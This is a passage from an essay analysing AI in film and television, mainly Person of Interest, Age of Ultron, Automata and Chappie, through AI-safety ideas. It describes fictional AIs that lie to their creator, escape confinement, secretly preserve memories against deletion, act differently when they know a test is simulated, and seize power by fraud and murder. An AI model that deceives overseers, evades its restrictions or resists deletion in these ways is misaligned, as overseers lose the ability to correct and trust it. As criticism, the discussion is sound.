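Bostrom disliked the film comparisons because of what he called a "good-story bias" in Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014). A film needs humanlike heroes, obstacles that get steadily harder and enough time for a plot, so film-makers choose from entertaining scenarios, which may have little overlap with the probable ones. He thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everybody was suddenly dead than that a platoon of men would fight off a robot army, but nobody would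 make a film of the first scenario. The plans of AIs in films also fail because screenwriters design them to, whereas he expected a real superintelligence's plans to work.

Some people objected that the films made concern about AI look silly. In the Motion Picture Association's *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* (2015), James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, suggested that so many stories of AI gone wrong may have desensitised viewers. Some journalists implied that the scientists got their ideas from films. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said *Transcendence* had certainly got Hawking thinking, and SiliconANGLE's *The 3 most terrifying A.I. films of the last 3 years* (2015) joked that he "may or may not" have got his pessimism from *Terminator*. A reader on an online forum recalled thinking that anyone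 who feared AI was a "loony", and believed that better arguments would have reached them sooner without all the weak ones.

The other complaint was that the films made AI look malevolent. In October 2015 a Reddit user told Hawking that people thought he believed in "Terminator-style" evil AI. According to the transcript published by the Future of Life Institute, Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what was said, and replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He explained that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project could flood an anthill without hating ants, and that people should avoid ending up in the ants' position. This time the press reported his point mostly accurately. The Independent, which had used his name in a headline about a film the year before, mentioned the ants in its headline and quoted the line about competence.

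But the scientists and entrepreneurs were partly responsible for the images too. Musk mentioned *Terminator* on CNBC, and a writer in The Conversation complained that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had given more credence to the idea of machines turning against humanity. Skynet is also a better example than its critics allow because, as another reader of the forum pointed out, it attacks after people try to switch it off, which fits the argument about instrumental goals.

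The argument for using films as news pegs is that they reached people who would never have read a paper on AI safety. Business Insider India hoped that Disney and Marvel were influential enough to bring the subject back into the mainstream. A film could also lead to a proper explanation. Bostrom described the good-story bias because his own publisher had asked him, "So would this be like Terminator?" The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015) took a subheading from HAL, then clearly explained how a machine told to make paperclips could destroy everyone without being evil. Bostrom told its interviewer that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible.

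None of this shows how many readers the film references attracted or what those readers understood. An experiment could measure their understanding. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the same account of Hawking's argument with or without a film in the headline and opening. A week later, they would ask the participants why a machine might do harm and whether the subject deserved serious research. A third group could read a version that mentions the film and explains what it gets wrong, as The Register did.

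Measuring reach would require publishers' records of how many people opened each version. Suppose a plain headline draws 1,000 readers and 40% of them understand the argument, while a film headline draws 3,000 and 20% understand it. With the film headline, 600 people understand the argument instead of 400, but 2,400 miss it instead of 600. If most of those 2,400 forget the article, the film reference was worth using. If they come away sure that the worry is about evil robots and dismiss better arguments later, Bostrom and Hawking had good reason to complain.

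## How does Person of Interest contrast a constrained superintelligence with an unconstrained one?

The io9 review with Hawking's name in its headline called Samaritan's plans "evil" but didn't discuss where they came from. *Person of Interest* gives that question a lot of attention. The series has two superintelligent systems that draw on much the same surveillance data. The maker of one restricted it in every way he could think of, while the other belongs to people who want it to rule.

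The CBS series ran for 103 episodes, from September 2011 to June 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government wants a computer that can search everyone's emails, phone calls and camera footage for signs of terrorism. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds one, called the Machine, with his business partner, Nathan Ingram, and they sell it to the government for a dollar. The Machine also predicts ordinary murders, which the government treats as irrelevant, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to prevent as many as he can. Their later allies are Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin; Lionel Fusco, a police detective; and Root, a hacker who thinks of the Machine as a god.

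According to io9's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.*, executives pushed the makers to avoid mentioning that the team's information came from the Machine. Greg Plageman, who ran the series with its creator, Jonathan Nolan, insisted that viewers had to know the show was about AI.

### The Machine's four restrictions

Finch restricts his all-seeing computer because he fears both what people would do with it and what it might become.

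The best-known constraint on the Machine limits what it can tell anyone. When it foresees a violent crime, it gives out only one person's Social Security number, and its users have to find out whether that person is the victim or the killer. In his essay *Person of Interest*, the science fiction novelist Peter Watts (2015) explained that Finch thinks nobody can stop terrorism without watching everyone, but doesn't trust the government to do the watching. The Machine can therefore point to a danger without revealing private details that corrupt officials could use against innocent people.

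The drawback is that users can misread a number. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, an entry written by fans of the series, describes the case of Owen Matthews. The Machine gives the government his number because an assassin plans to crash the plane he is on, but officials assume the danger is that Matthews will embarrass the country by testifying. A few more words would have prevented the mistake. Instead, the Machine gets Reese onto the same plane, which goes well beyond giving out a number.

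Finch also made the Machine a closed system. Nobody can log in to it from outside, and people normally need physical access to its hardware to change its code, so a hacker cannot take it over. This makes the Machine very hard for Finch to repair. When an agent of Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, puts a virus on the Defense Department's network, the virus reaches the Machine anyway. Numbers start arriving too late, so at least four people die.

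The restriction keeps people out of the Machine but doesn't stop the Machine from acting outside. After the virus, the Machine impersonates an official to confirm an order for its own removal, and over five weeks it moves itself into the American power grid. At first even Finch doesn't know where it has gone. The confinement is weak because Finch left the Machine many ways to act on the world.

Finch's harshest restriction is on the Machine's memory. Every midnight the Machine deletes itself, and 1.618 seconds later it returns with only its core code and the numbers relevant to national security. Finch tells Ingram that letting it develop beyond what he programmed is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". Ingram thinks the nightly deletion is cruel, because memories make us who we are. He also finds it morally abhorrent that the deletion removes the numbers of people in ordinary danger.

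The Machine gets around the deletion of its memories by having people retype them. Under the name Ernest Thornhill, it poses as the head of a company and hires an office of typists online. Every night it prints out its memories in encrypted form, and every day the typists key the characters back in. According to Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life*, the typists are paid but don't know why they are doing the work.

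Finch's deletion covers only the Machine's own storage, not paper in an office. To close this gap, he would have had to keep the Machine away from printers, bank accounts and job advertisements, or check everyone it could pay.

The last restriction is that the Machine answers to a single administrator. This keeps officials from ordering it to track their opponents, but it also means that nobody can overrule Finch when he is wrong. Ingram secretly builds a back door that sends him the irrelevant numbers, which he uses to try to save people. Finch finds out in September 2010, removes Ingram's remaining privileges and suspends the back door. About two weeks later, Ingram dies in a bombing. When Finch reactivates the back door, he discovers that the Machine had predicted the danger to Ingram and classed it as irrelevant.

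The arrangement also has to work after a crash. Finch programmed the Machine to call a certain public telephone after a forced restart and give whoever answers full control for 24 hours. The safeguard is meant to let the right person back in, but the Machine cannot verify who that is. Decima designed its virus to force such a restart, so its agents only have to reach the telephone first. Finch rewires the line in time, and Reese and Root both receive the call.

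### The versions that failed

The October 2014 episode "Prophets" shows how Finch became so cautious. On 13 October 2001, he is teaching an early version of the Machine about morality when he notices a line of code he didn't write. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's timeline, he asks who added it, and the program answers that the administrator did. Finch is the administrator, so he knows this is a lie and shuts the program down.

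On 29 November another version locks Ingram out and tries to get into his laptop, from which it could escape. It ignores Finch's commands until he unplugs it. On 31 December a version that Finch has refused to let out overheats a server to start a fire, putting Finch at risk of suffocation from the fire-suppression gas. He puts out the fire and smashes the computer with a hammer. He tells Ingram that he will try again the next day, and he wants to show the next version how to care.

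Finch later counts 43 versions, of which 42 tried to trick or kill him. Each was trying to do something he could prevent, so it concealed a change, shut out an administrator or tried to get rid of him. The episode gives no sign that any of them hated him. This is the argument about instrumental goals, and Finch comes close to stating it when he says, according to TV Tropes' recap *Season 4, Episode 5*, that human beings are born with friendliness, whereas AIs "are only born with objectives".

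Finch is less clear about why the last version turned out differently. Fans usually say that it learned to care, which is what he told Ingram he would try to teach it. But in the same episode he tells Root that he could control it only "by crippling it". If the Machine cares about people, it would still protect them without the restrictions, but if only the restrictions make it behave, removing them would be a disaster. Moral lessons can't be enough, because the October version lied to him during one.

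Finch's method of selection could also let a hostile version survive by hiding its hostility, because he destroys every version he catches misbehaving and keeps the first one he doesn't catch. Suppose that out of every hundred versions, two really care about people and two are hostile but hide it well enough to pass. The first version to pass is then as likely to be hostile as friendly, however many he has already destroyed. Finch caught the October version only because it left its extra line where he could see it. He seems to understand the problem, since he restricts even the version he keeps.

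### The stock exchange and the chess lesson

"If-Then-Else", broadcast in January 2015, is told largely from the Machine's point of view and shows how it makes a decision. Samaritan has attacked the New York Stock Exchange. Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco go into its basement to install software that will stop the market crash, but Samaritan has set a trap, and gunmen pin them down in a break room. Shaw is on a subway train trying to get the access codes they need when a man called Gary threatens to set off a bomb vest. Root asks the Machine for help, and it simulates one plan after another in the few seconds it has.

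Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* describes the three plans that viewers see. In option 336,742, Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco deal with the lift. Shaw shoots Gary, the codes never arrive, Finch dies and the economy collapses. The Machine swaps the pairs in option 506,738, and Reese and Root die. In option 833,333, the four stay together, and Shaw talks Gary down instead of shooting him. To save time, the Machine replaces some of the dialogue in this simulation with descriptions, so Reese says, "Coolly delivered sadistic warning."

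The third plan saves the market but gives the team only a 2.07% chance of getting out by the lift. The Machine chooses it because it has found nothing better. When Shaw arrives with explosives, the chance rises to 22.48%. Then the lift stops working. Shaw runs to a button on the far side of the corridor to restart it, and one of Samaritan's agents shoots her as the doors close with the others inside.

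Between the simulations, the episode goes back to 2003, when Finch teaches the Machine chess on a park bench and it texts him its moves. incidentnormal's *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy* transcribes two of these scenes. In the first, the Machine doesn't make an opening move. Finch supposes that the number of possible games has frightened it, and reassures it that it will have almost endless ways to correct a mistake. By the last scene, it is beating him easily, and he explains why he dislikes chess. He says the game comes from a brutal age when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others, but "Real people aren't pieces", and nobody may sacrifice them.

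Following Finch's rule can mean that fewer people survive. If five trapped people stay together, for example, there might be a 20% chance that all of them survive and an 80% chance that none does. If they leave one behind to die, the other four might have a 60% chance. The first plan saves one person on average and the second saves 2.4. Finch's rule forbids the second plan, the equivalent of sacrificing a pawn in chess, whatever the odds. It does allow someone to volunteer, as Shaw does.

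It is harder to say whether the Machine has accepted the rule. In the fans' account, it rejects the first plan because it needs Finch to operate, and the second because it needs Root to communicate and Reese to carry out the mission. A chess player protects a queen for similar reasons. Sparing Gary is useful as well as kind, because the codes don't arrive in either of the plans where Shaw shoots him. To show what the Machine values, the writers would have needed to include a plan that worked but killed someone it had no use for.

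### Samaritan

Arthur Claypool, a former classmate of Finch's, began Samaritan at the National Security Agency, and Congress cancelled it when the Machine was ready first. Decima's director, John Greer, later gets hold of it and persuades the government to connect it to the surveillance feeds the Machine once had. Samaritan is an open system, so its operators can ask it about anyone and get a full answer instead of a number.

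The government is nominally in charge of Samaritan, but Greer intends to take orders from the AI, not give them. He is a former British spy who lived through the Blitz and the Cold War, and Nolan told io9 that this life had convinced Greer that "humans make terrible rulers". MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* summarises a scene in which Greer tells Finch that the world needs structure and Samaritan will provide it.

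Both systems sort the population. The Machine looks for people about to kill or die and sets aside those who don't matter to national security. Samaritan also tags "deviants", people who might disrupt the order it wants, and is willing to remove them before they have done anything. At the end of the fourth season, the official who nominally oversees Samaritan uncovers what looks like a terrorist plot. Greer tells her the plot was a test to identify people society would be better without. She has failed the test, and his men take her away.

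In "Prophets", Samaritan rigs an election. Simon Lee, a pollster, predicts that the governor of New York will win by 52% to 48%, but the result is the reverse, and he refuses to believe he was wrong. The winner then collapses and dies at her own celebration, and the office passes to her running mate, who is soon repeating Greer's phrases in a speech. Samaritan rigged the election to put him in office, and it has done the same thing 57 more times around the country. It decides to kill Lee for asking questions. Finch saves him by convincing him that his figures were wrong, which destroys his confidence in the one thing he is good at. Finch and Root had also planned to blackmail the winner into resigning, so the people protecting free choice manipulate others a good deal too.

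Samaritan's other demonstrations are the market crash and a day on which it suspends crime. The day without crime benefits everyone who would have been a victim, and Samaritan probably sees it as no different in kind from the election. When the two AIs meet through human representatives, they argue about whether people do better with free will or firm guidance. Samaritan wants less violence and disorder, and freedom is, in Russell's terms, one of the variables its objective leaves out.

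Plageman said in io9's *Forget Skynet* that nobody knew whether a real AI would have a moral sense. So the writers created two AIs, one moral and "one which may not be at all", and put the second in control. He thought the Machine might also be able to crash a market or stop crime for a day, but that it wasn't coded to do so and might decide against it. In his account, the two AIs differ less in power than in how they are willing to use it.

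Nolan liked to ask what would happen if a superintelligence had already taken over. He thought people might not notice, because they no longer attribute the weather to gods and have heard so many conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real one. In the show, Samaritan's best protection is that Lee's story sounds mad to other people.

### The congressman, the typists and the virus

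The Machine's own morals come into question before Samaritan is running. Late in the third season, it decides that the best way to protect human life is to have a congressman assassinated, because his death would keep Samaritan from getting started. Reese and Shaw refuse to kill him. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest Deus Ex Machina* (2014) notes Root's bitter remark that killing him would have prevented everything that followed, including the deaths of dozens of innocent people, and suggests that the writers deliberately left viewers to decide who was right.

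By the story's dates, the Machine had heard Finch's chess lesson eleven years before, yet it still proposed to sacrifice a congressman. He survived because the Machine relied on people to kill him, and they refused. It accepted their refusal, although the consequences for itself were terrible. A corrigible system would behave this way, but Finch had never listed dependence on people to carry out its plans among his restrictions.

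Root objects to the Machine's restrictions. Early in the series she accuses Finch of creating a god and enslaving it without giving it a voice. When she finds the typists and learns about the nightly deletion, she says, "You killed it every night." The Gizmodo reviewer agreed with her and took the typists' office as proof that the Machine was alive and had a survival instinct. Nolan also sided with her. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* quotes him telling reporters that Finch had made a life and then "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing".

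The typists are weaker evidence that the Machine has experiences than the reviewer thought. A program that predicts crimes does its job better if it remembers the previous day, so it has a reason to save its memories whether or not it experiences anything. But Finch cannot be sure that the Machine has no experiences. If it does, he has been doing something terrible to it for years by deleting its memories, and the deletion didn't even work. He eventually comes round to this view, and when he rebuilds the Machine in 2015, after Samaritan has nearly destroyed it, he promises not to take its memory again.

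By then Finch's caution seems likely to lose him the war. Root sets small copies of the two AIs against each other in simulations, and the Machine's copy loses more than ten billion times. Root writes defences for the Machine, but out of respect for Finch she makes them available only with his permission. After Samaritan's people kill her, he drops his old rules and asks the Machine for help. He steals a computer virus called ICE-9, which can destroy Samaritan but will also destroy the Machine and cripple much of the world's computing.

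Before Finch uses the virus, the Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which he never built the Machine. He finds the result hard to judge. Some of his friends' lives look different, and Samaritan still comes into being, with nobody to oppose it. The Machine could release the virus itself, but it leaves the decision to Finch, knowing that he will probably end its existence, and he releases the virus.

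This is the clearest case of corrigibility in the series. The Machine can act, has a strong view about what should happen and has good reason to save itself, but it waits for a person to choose. The sacrifice is only partial, because a copy of the Machine escapes to a satellite, defeats the last copy of Samaritan there and returns to Earth a week later.

### What the critics thought

Critics liked the series more as it went on. Rotten Tomatoes counted 63% of reviews of the first season as favourable and 100% for each of the other four, though from no more than 14 critics per season. The A.V. Club review *Person Of Interest* gave the episode "Prophets" an A and admired the pairing of Finch, a creator turned sceptic, with Root, a psychopath turned disciple. But the audience shrank from an average of about 16 million for the second season to about 6.5 million for the last episode.

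Watts gave up on *Person of Interest* after a month because of its stock characters and its weekly rescue plots, which reduced the Machine to "a fortune-cookie dispenser". Actors, civil servants and scientists kept telling him to try again. When he caught up in 2015, he still found the exposition clumsy but called the series perhaps the "most consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen.

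Watts had been dreading another HAL, but a scene early in the second season won him over. Reese looks into a street camera and demands help finding Finch, who has been kidnapped. A public telephone rings. The voice on the line is a string of code words, each cut from a recording of a different speaker, and then the line goes dead. Watts wrote that the Machine might be awake, but "it is not remotely like us".

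Nolan intended this. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, he compared the Machine to the CIA in 1959, when one group was trying to assassinate Fidel Castro and another down the hall was trying to befriend him. Yet the last season gives up much of the strangeness that Watts had praised a year earlier. After Root's death, the Machine takes on her voice and manner, and it talks about not having "the heart" to have her cremated. Nolan said he wanted to complete its journey from a notion to a person. This made the finale moving, but it also made the Machine much easier to trust.

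### What keeps the Machine safe?

In the episode "Prophets", Root tells Finch that the difference between the Machine and Samaritan is "you" (quoted in sunbunny, 2014, *Person of Interest Prophets*). The series contains enough other cases to test her claim.

| System | Who made or directed it | Restrictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 42 failed versions | Finch | Shut in on his computers | Lied, tried to escape, tried to kill him |
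| The Machine before the virus | Finch | All four | Protected people, secretly kept its memories |
| The Machine after the virus | Finch, with Root as its representative | Memory and voice regained | Protected people, asked for one killing |
| The Machine as first rebuilt | Finch | Open system, memory kept | Attacked its own team |
| Samaritan | Claypool, then Greer | Few | Took power by fraud and murder |

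Finch's decency cannot be the whole explanation, because he also made the 42 versions that failed. It probably helped in another way, by making him willing to destroy his own work 42 times and start again. Samaritan never went through anything comparable. TV Tropes points out that Claypool had no chance to test and debug his prototype, so Samaritan might have turned out badly even under a kind owner. Greer may also have changed it. Nolan said before the fourth season that viewers would have to find out what "precepts and ideas" Greer had added to the original code.

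The restrictions don't explain the difference either. The Machine gets around or outlives nearly all of them and goes on saving people. Gizmodo noted that Samaritan's maker had also repeatedly erased its memories, so both systems had been through the harshest of Finch's measures. The restrictions may have given Finch time to teach the Machine, but by the end they are not what restrains it.

That leaves the Machine's values, which fit the cases best, but even these turn out to be fragile. When Finch first rebuilds the Machine, it has lost its sense of time, so everything it has recorded seems to be happening today. It sees Finch trying to kill it 42 times, Root committing murders and Reese working for the CIA. It classifies all three people as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch changes its mind by showing it pictures of the people it has helped to save. Nobody had altered its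 values, but it nearly killed its friends by applying them to a muddled record.

The series never shows how Finch instilled the Machine's values. It shows him teaching the Machine chess, but a lesson didn't work on the version that lied. He solved the problem that the institutes of the AI risk debate were founded to study off screen, at some point between taking a hammer to an earlier version and giving the chess lesson on a park bench.

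The contrast is unfair in this respect, because the Machine is both the restricted system and the loyal one. Each time the team loosens a restriction, their trust is rewarded. The restrictions were a mistake only because this system happened to be friendly, which the writers knew and Finch did not, but viewers can easily conclude that they were a mistake from the beginning. The same leniency with any of the other 42 versions would have killed Finch. Nolan told reporters that nobody could argue the Machine wasn't benevolent, since it saves people, but Samaritan also saved people on the day without crime.

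Testing wouldn't necessarily have helped Finch. The Machine later suggests that it lost the ten billion simulated battles because it knew they were simulations. This is good news for the team, who had believed it too weak to win, but it also means the Machine behaves differently when it knows the situation isn't real. A hostile system that did the same could pass any number of tests.

Nolan's comparison with the CIA gives another reason for doubt. He said that the Machine has a different relationship with each person and honours the terms that Finch wanted for his. If so, Finch sees mainly the side that respects his rules, and he could know the Machine for years without learning how it treats people who set none. In the finale, Samaritan is about to fire a missile at an antenna, and whoever goes there to upload the Machine's copy will die. Finch means to go, but Reese has secretly arranged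 with the Machine to take his place, so it sends Finch up the wrong building while Reese goes to the antenna on a roof nearby. The trick is an act of kindness, but it also repeats the first thing Finch caught the October version doing, which was telling its administrator something false because it had other plans.

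## What goes wrong when a screen robot is given a mission, fixed rules or an upbringing?

*Person of Interest* never shows how Finch gave the Machine its values. Three films released within eight months of each other show more of why their robots behave as they do. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), an inventor gives a machine a mission. In *Automata* (2014), a company builds two fixed rules into every robot it makes. In *Chappie* (2015), a robot wakes up knowing nothing and learns from whoever is looking after it.

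Bostrom discussed similar methods in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, which used Ultron to introduce the problem of controlling a superintelligence. He thought confinement might help at first, but that the machine could trick its guards into letting it out, so its makers would have to shape its goals. They could write rules for it, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, or give it only modest goals. They could also make a weaker machine benevolent and then increase its intelligence, or have a superintelligent machine work out what people value.

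### How Ultron gets from peace to extinction

Tony Stark (Robert Downey Jr.), the inventor who fights as Iron Man, knows that his team, the Avengers, cannot deal with every threat to Earth. He says he sees "a suit of armor around the world", in a line quoted by the study-guide site Shmoop. He and the scientist Bruce Banner discover an AI inside the gem of an alien sceptre and secretly use it to complete Ultron, a peacekeeping program that Stark had shelved. According to TV Tropes, Stark modelled the program on himself and meant it to lead an army of drones.

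Ultron (James Spader) wakes up unexpectedly, attacks Stark's AI assistant JARVIS, and walks in on the Avengers in a crude robot body. He tells them they want to protect the world but don't want it to change, and asks how humanity can be saved if it isn't allowed to evolve. Stark wanted to keep people safe, but within minutes Ultron has replaced that aim with improving them.

He then says there is only one path to peace. Popular Science quotes this as "your extinction" and takes it to refer to humans, but in TV Tropes' fuller version of the speech he says "the Avengers' extinction". At this point he has named only the people most likely to stop him. The film reveals his wider plan much later, when Wanda Maximoff, a telepath who has been helping him, reads his mind and changes sides.

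Ultron does what the argument about instrumental goals predicts. He escapes with the sceptre, builds himself a better body and an army of drones, recruits Wanda and her brother, and obtains vibranium, a rare metal. He also has a scientist start making him a third, much stronger body. Like Max in *Transcendence*, the Avengers cannot work out the machine's final aim from the resources it gathers.

Ultron's final plan is to lift part of a city into the sky and drop it like a meteor. Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)* explains that he admires extinction events because the species that survive them go on to advance, and puts the expected death toll at 99% of the population. It also points out that the survivors might be the people most willing to kill others and steal their supplies, which would not improve the species.

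By the end, Ultron's aim seems to have changed again, from improving humanity to replacing it entirely. Everyday Power's *25 Ultron Quotes for Fans of Marvel's The Avengers* includes his prediction that the only thing living in the world will be metal.

### Is this a misspecified goal?

Popular Science suggested that Ultron's plan is what Bostrom "might call" perverse instantiation, the result of a misspecified goal. For example, a machine told to make someone smile might paralyse their facial muscles. Godwin (2015), in *Building Ultron*, read the film similarly, as the story of an AI that treats an order to protect the planet as permission to wipe out humanity.

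To judge this reading, we would need to know how Stark defined peace, and the film doesn't include his definition. Suppose he told Ultron to minimise violent deaths, and that 500,000 people out of 7 billion die violently every year. If the people Ultron kills count towards the total, exterminating humanity adds 7 billion deaths, and it would take 14,000 years to prevent that many. But if Stark judges him only on the annual figure from next year onwards, killing everyone this year keeps that figure at zero. Stark might have thought the two instructions meant the same thing.

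Ultron's resentment of Stark is harder to explain as the result of a badly written instruction. When the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue remarks that Ultron sounds like Stark, Ultron loses his temper and cuts off Klaue's arm. Ultron already has the vibranium, so the injury does nothing for peace, evolution or his own safety. A machine that was only carrying out its instruction would have had no reason to care about the comparison.

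Joss Whedon, who wrote and directed the film, wanted Ultron to be angry. He told de Semlyen, in *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*, that Ultron was "not a creature of logic". /Film's *Joss Whedon Explains Ultron As A "Genuinely Disturbed" Robot* quotes more of the remark, in which he also called Ultron "genuinely disturbed". In Empire's *Joss Whedon Talks Ultron In The Avengers Sequel*, he said he loved the character "because he's so pissed off".

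But Whedon also partly supported the other reading. He told reporters visiting the set that viewers should feel Ultron "will never understand that he's not the hero", according to Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster for ‘Avengers’*. A villain who sincerely believes he is doing what he was made for is closer to Russell's examples than one who knows he is evil. Whedon hoped people would understand Ultron's pain even if they didn't agree with him.

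Ultron's mission and his resentment explain different parts of the story. Anger alone would have given him a motive to kill Stark, but not to think about the future of the species. If he had only the mission, he might still have come up with the meteor, but he would have had no reason to insult the Avengers and announce that he was going to destroy them, since it would have been much safer to say nothing until the city was in the air.

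The alien gem makes the cause still less certain. In the comics, a different scientist creates Ultron. Whedon chose Stark because that made his relationship with Ultron more interesting. He said in We Got This Covered's *Joss Whedon Explains His Changes To Ultron In Avengers* that the story had to make Ultron the heroes' "responsibility without making it their fault". The gem helps with this because Stark and Banner put it into their program without understanding it. Ultron's ideas may have come from the gem and not from Stark's instruction, in which case a better instruction might not have helped.

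Russell objected to this kind of story in an essay for BBVA OpenMind. He wrote that many novels and films had turned a reasonable unease about AI into "spontaneously evil machine consciousness", which he considered extremely unlikely and impossible for engineers to do anything about. Ultron may have a badly chosen objective as well as an evil consciousness, but viewers can easily miss the objective. Raffaele Alberto Ventura's review in Philosophy Now describes a system that became self-conscious, stopped wanting to obey its creator and revolted.

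The AI researcher Daniel Weld was also thinking of the conscious rebel when the Motion Picture Association asked him about the film. He thought it "pretty far fetched" that an AI would come up with free will and motivation and try to hurt people, and said he would worry more about biotechnology or an asteroid. This is a good objection to the Ultron who hates Stark, but it doesn't apply to a machine that kills people while minimising violent deaths, because its makers gave it its motivation.

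Some critics complained that Ultron turns against humanity too fast. Christopher Orr, quoted on the blog Opus, wrote that Ultron has no sooner woken up than he is announcing his plans to eradicate humanity. This would be poor character development for a human villain, but a machine with a badly chosen objective has it from the moment someone switches it on, so it doesn't need to turn against anybody.

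### What Vision adds

The third body that Ultron orders becomes one of the heroes. It contains vibranium, artificial tissue and the gem from the sceptre, and Ultron is uploading himself into it when the Avengers interrupt him and steal it. JARVIS has survived by hiding on the internet, so Stark and Banner upload him into the body instead. The other Avengers fight them over this until Thor, the Norse god on the team, brings the body to life. The new being, Vision (Paul Bettany), helps to defeat Ultron and destroys his last drone.

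In Avengers: Age of Ultron, Ultron and Vision have the same gem and two of the same makers, so neither the gem nor Stark's carelessness can be enough to produce a murderer. The most obvious difference is that Vision is built partly from JARVIS, who had worked for Stark for years before he got a powerful body. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion of starting with a weaker machine that means well and then making it more intelligent. But Vision also isn't given a peacekeeping mission, and the film changes too many things at once for viewers to tell whether JARVIS is the reason he turns out well.

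In his article *The Avengers*, the critic Shamus Young found *Avengers: Age of Ultron* "ridiculously fast-and-loose" about whether Vision has Ultron's mind or JARVIS's. The director, Joss Whedon, wanted some of this uncertainty. *Joss Whedon discusses The Vision and Ultron from Avengers* (Collinson, 2015) quotes him as saying that Vision arrives free of pain and self-doubt and is very certain, "but we're not certain what he's certain of". In the film, Vision admits to the Avengers that he might be a monster without knowing it.

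The Avengers decide to trust Vision because he picks up Thor's hammer, which only a worthy person can lift. The hammer is a perfect alignment test because it measures Vision's character rather than how he behaves when watched, and he can't cheat. Real engineers have no such test. Without the hammer, Stark would have had no good answer to teammates who thought he was repeating his mistake with Ultron, since he had activated another powerful machine without knowing what its goals would be.

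Vision makes the film less hostile to technology than its plot suggests, because the Avengers respond to a disastrous AI by making another one. Ventura's review compares Thor attacking Ultron with a hammer to Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, but concludes that the film isn't Luddite.

### The two protocols in Automata

In *Automata*, solar flares have killed more than 99% of the world's population. The survivors build humanoid robots called Pilgrims to help them rebuild, but the robots fail to stop the desert from spreading and by 2044 are doing manual labour. Every Pilgrim has two protocols that nobody can change. It cannot harm any form of life, and it cannot repair or alter itself or another robot.

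Critics compared these protocols with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". Asimov's robots may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect themselves, with earlier laws taking priority over later ones. The Pilgrims have no law requiring obedience or self-protection. Their second protocol is nearly the reverse of Asimov's third law, since it forbids even a damaged Pilgrim to repair itself.

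| Protocol | Permits | Forbids | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not harm any form of life | Refusing orders; self-destruction | Attacking people, even in self-defence | Indirect harm; taking someone where he doesn't want to go; the survival of humanity as a whole |
| Do not repair or alter any robot | Repairs by people | Self-repair, upgrades and repairs to other robots | Building a new robot from spare parts |

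Jacq Vaucan (Antonio Banderas) investigates insurance claims for ROC, the robots' manufacturer. A policeman claims to him that he shot a robot that was modifying itself. Jacq tracks down another robot he suspects of stealing parts, and it sets itself on fire. He assumes a human engineer is tampering with the robots. After ROC's assassins kill an engineer he has consulted, he escapes in a car driven by Cleo, one of the modified robots.

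The car chase shows how much depends on the meaning of "harm". The first protocol still binds Cleo when she drives into a maze of posts, where both cars crash and the assassins die. Perhaps she didn't foresee the crash, or perhaps leading people into danger doesn't count as harming them. The words "any form of life" are just as hard to interpret. A robot that took them literally couldn't harvest wheat or disinfect a wound, so ROC must have defined them more narrowly in the program than in the rule people quote.

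Cleo then takes Jacq into the desert, where she and three other robots ignore his orders to take him home. They keep him alive, because the protocol also requires that, but they aren't concerned about the survival of his species. When Jacq meets the robot that has been modifying the others, it tells him that no form of life can inhabit the planet forever, and that humanity will continue through the robots it built. A robot can therefore save every person it meets and still accept human extinction, as long as it doesn't do the killing.

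The second protocol had been protecting the first, because robots that cannot alter robots cannot remove the ban on harm. Once the second protocol fails, the robots can repair themselves and design successors. They use a nuclear battery from Jacq to finish a new kind of robot, something like a cross between a dog and an insect, which has neither protocol. When ROC's men attack the camp, the new robot pushes their leader, Conway, off a cliff as he is about to shoot Jacq.

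For this to happen, the older robots only had to build a machine that could attack people. The ban on harm may still work perfectly in every Pilgrim, but it now protects people from a shrinking share of the robots.

ROC's origin story contains a warning that the film doesn't develop. ROC's first robot brain had no limits on its intelligence, and the engineers had it design the protocols before they switched it off. ROC then limited the intelligence of all later robots so that they could never break the protocols. This is a crude version of Bostrom's last option, in which people use a superintelligent machine to make AI safe. But the engineers were not clever enough to write the protocols themselves, so they probably would not have noticed if the brain had left a way around them.

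*Automata* never explains how the second protocol failed. Jacq comes to accept that the first robot to modify itself simply evolved, as humans did, so the film shows the consequences of losing a rule better than it shows how a robot might lose one. It also makes the new robot's freedom look harmless, because the robot kills a murderer and spares Jacq, who had been ready to shoot it.

Most critics disliked the film. Rotten Tomatoes counted 30% of 33 reviews as favourable, and Jay Weissberg of Variety called it a "dystopic mess" that borrowed from many earlier films.

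### Chappie's teachers

In *Chappie*, a company called Tetravaal supplies robots to the Johannesburg police. Their designer, Deon Wilson (Dev Patel), writes a program that he hopes will think and feel like a person, but his employer won't let him test it. He steals a damaged police robot due for destruction, but a gang kidnaps him on the way home and orders him to reprogram the robot to help with a robbery. When he installs his program, the robot wakes up as frightened as a small child.

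The robot, Chappie (Sharlto Copley), now has teachers who want different things. According to an Inverse article for the film's tenth anniversary, Ninja wants a criminal, Yolandi wants a child to look after, and Deon wants to find out what his program can do. According to Christianity Today, Deon tells Chappie that he is his "Maker" and that Chappie should always do the right thing, and Chappie promises him that he won't kill anyone or commit crimes.

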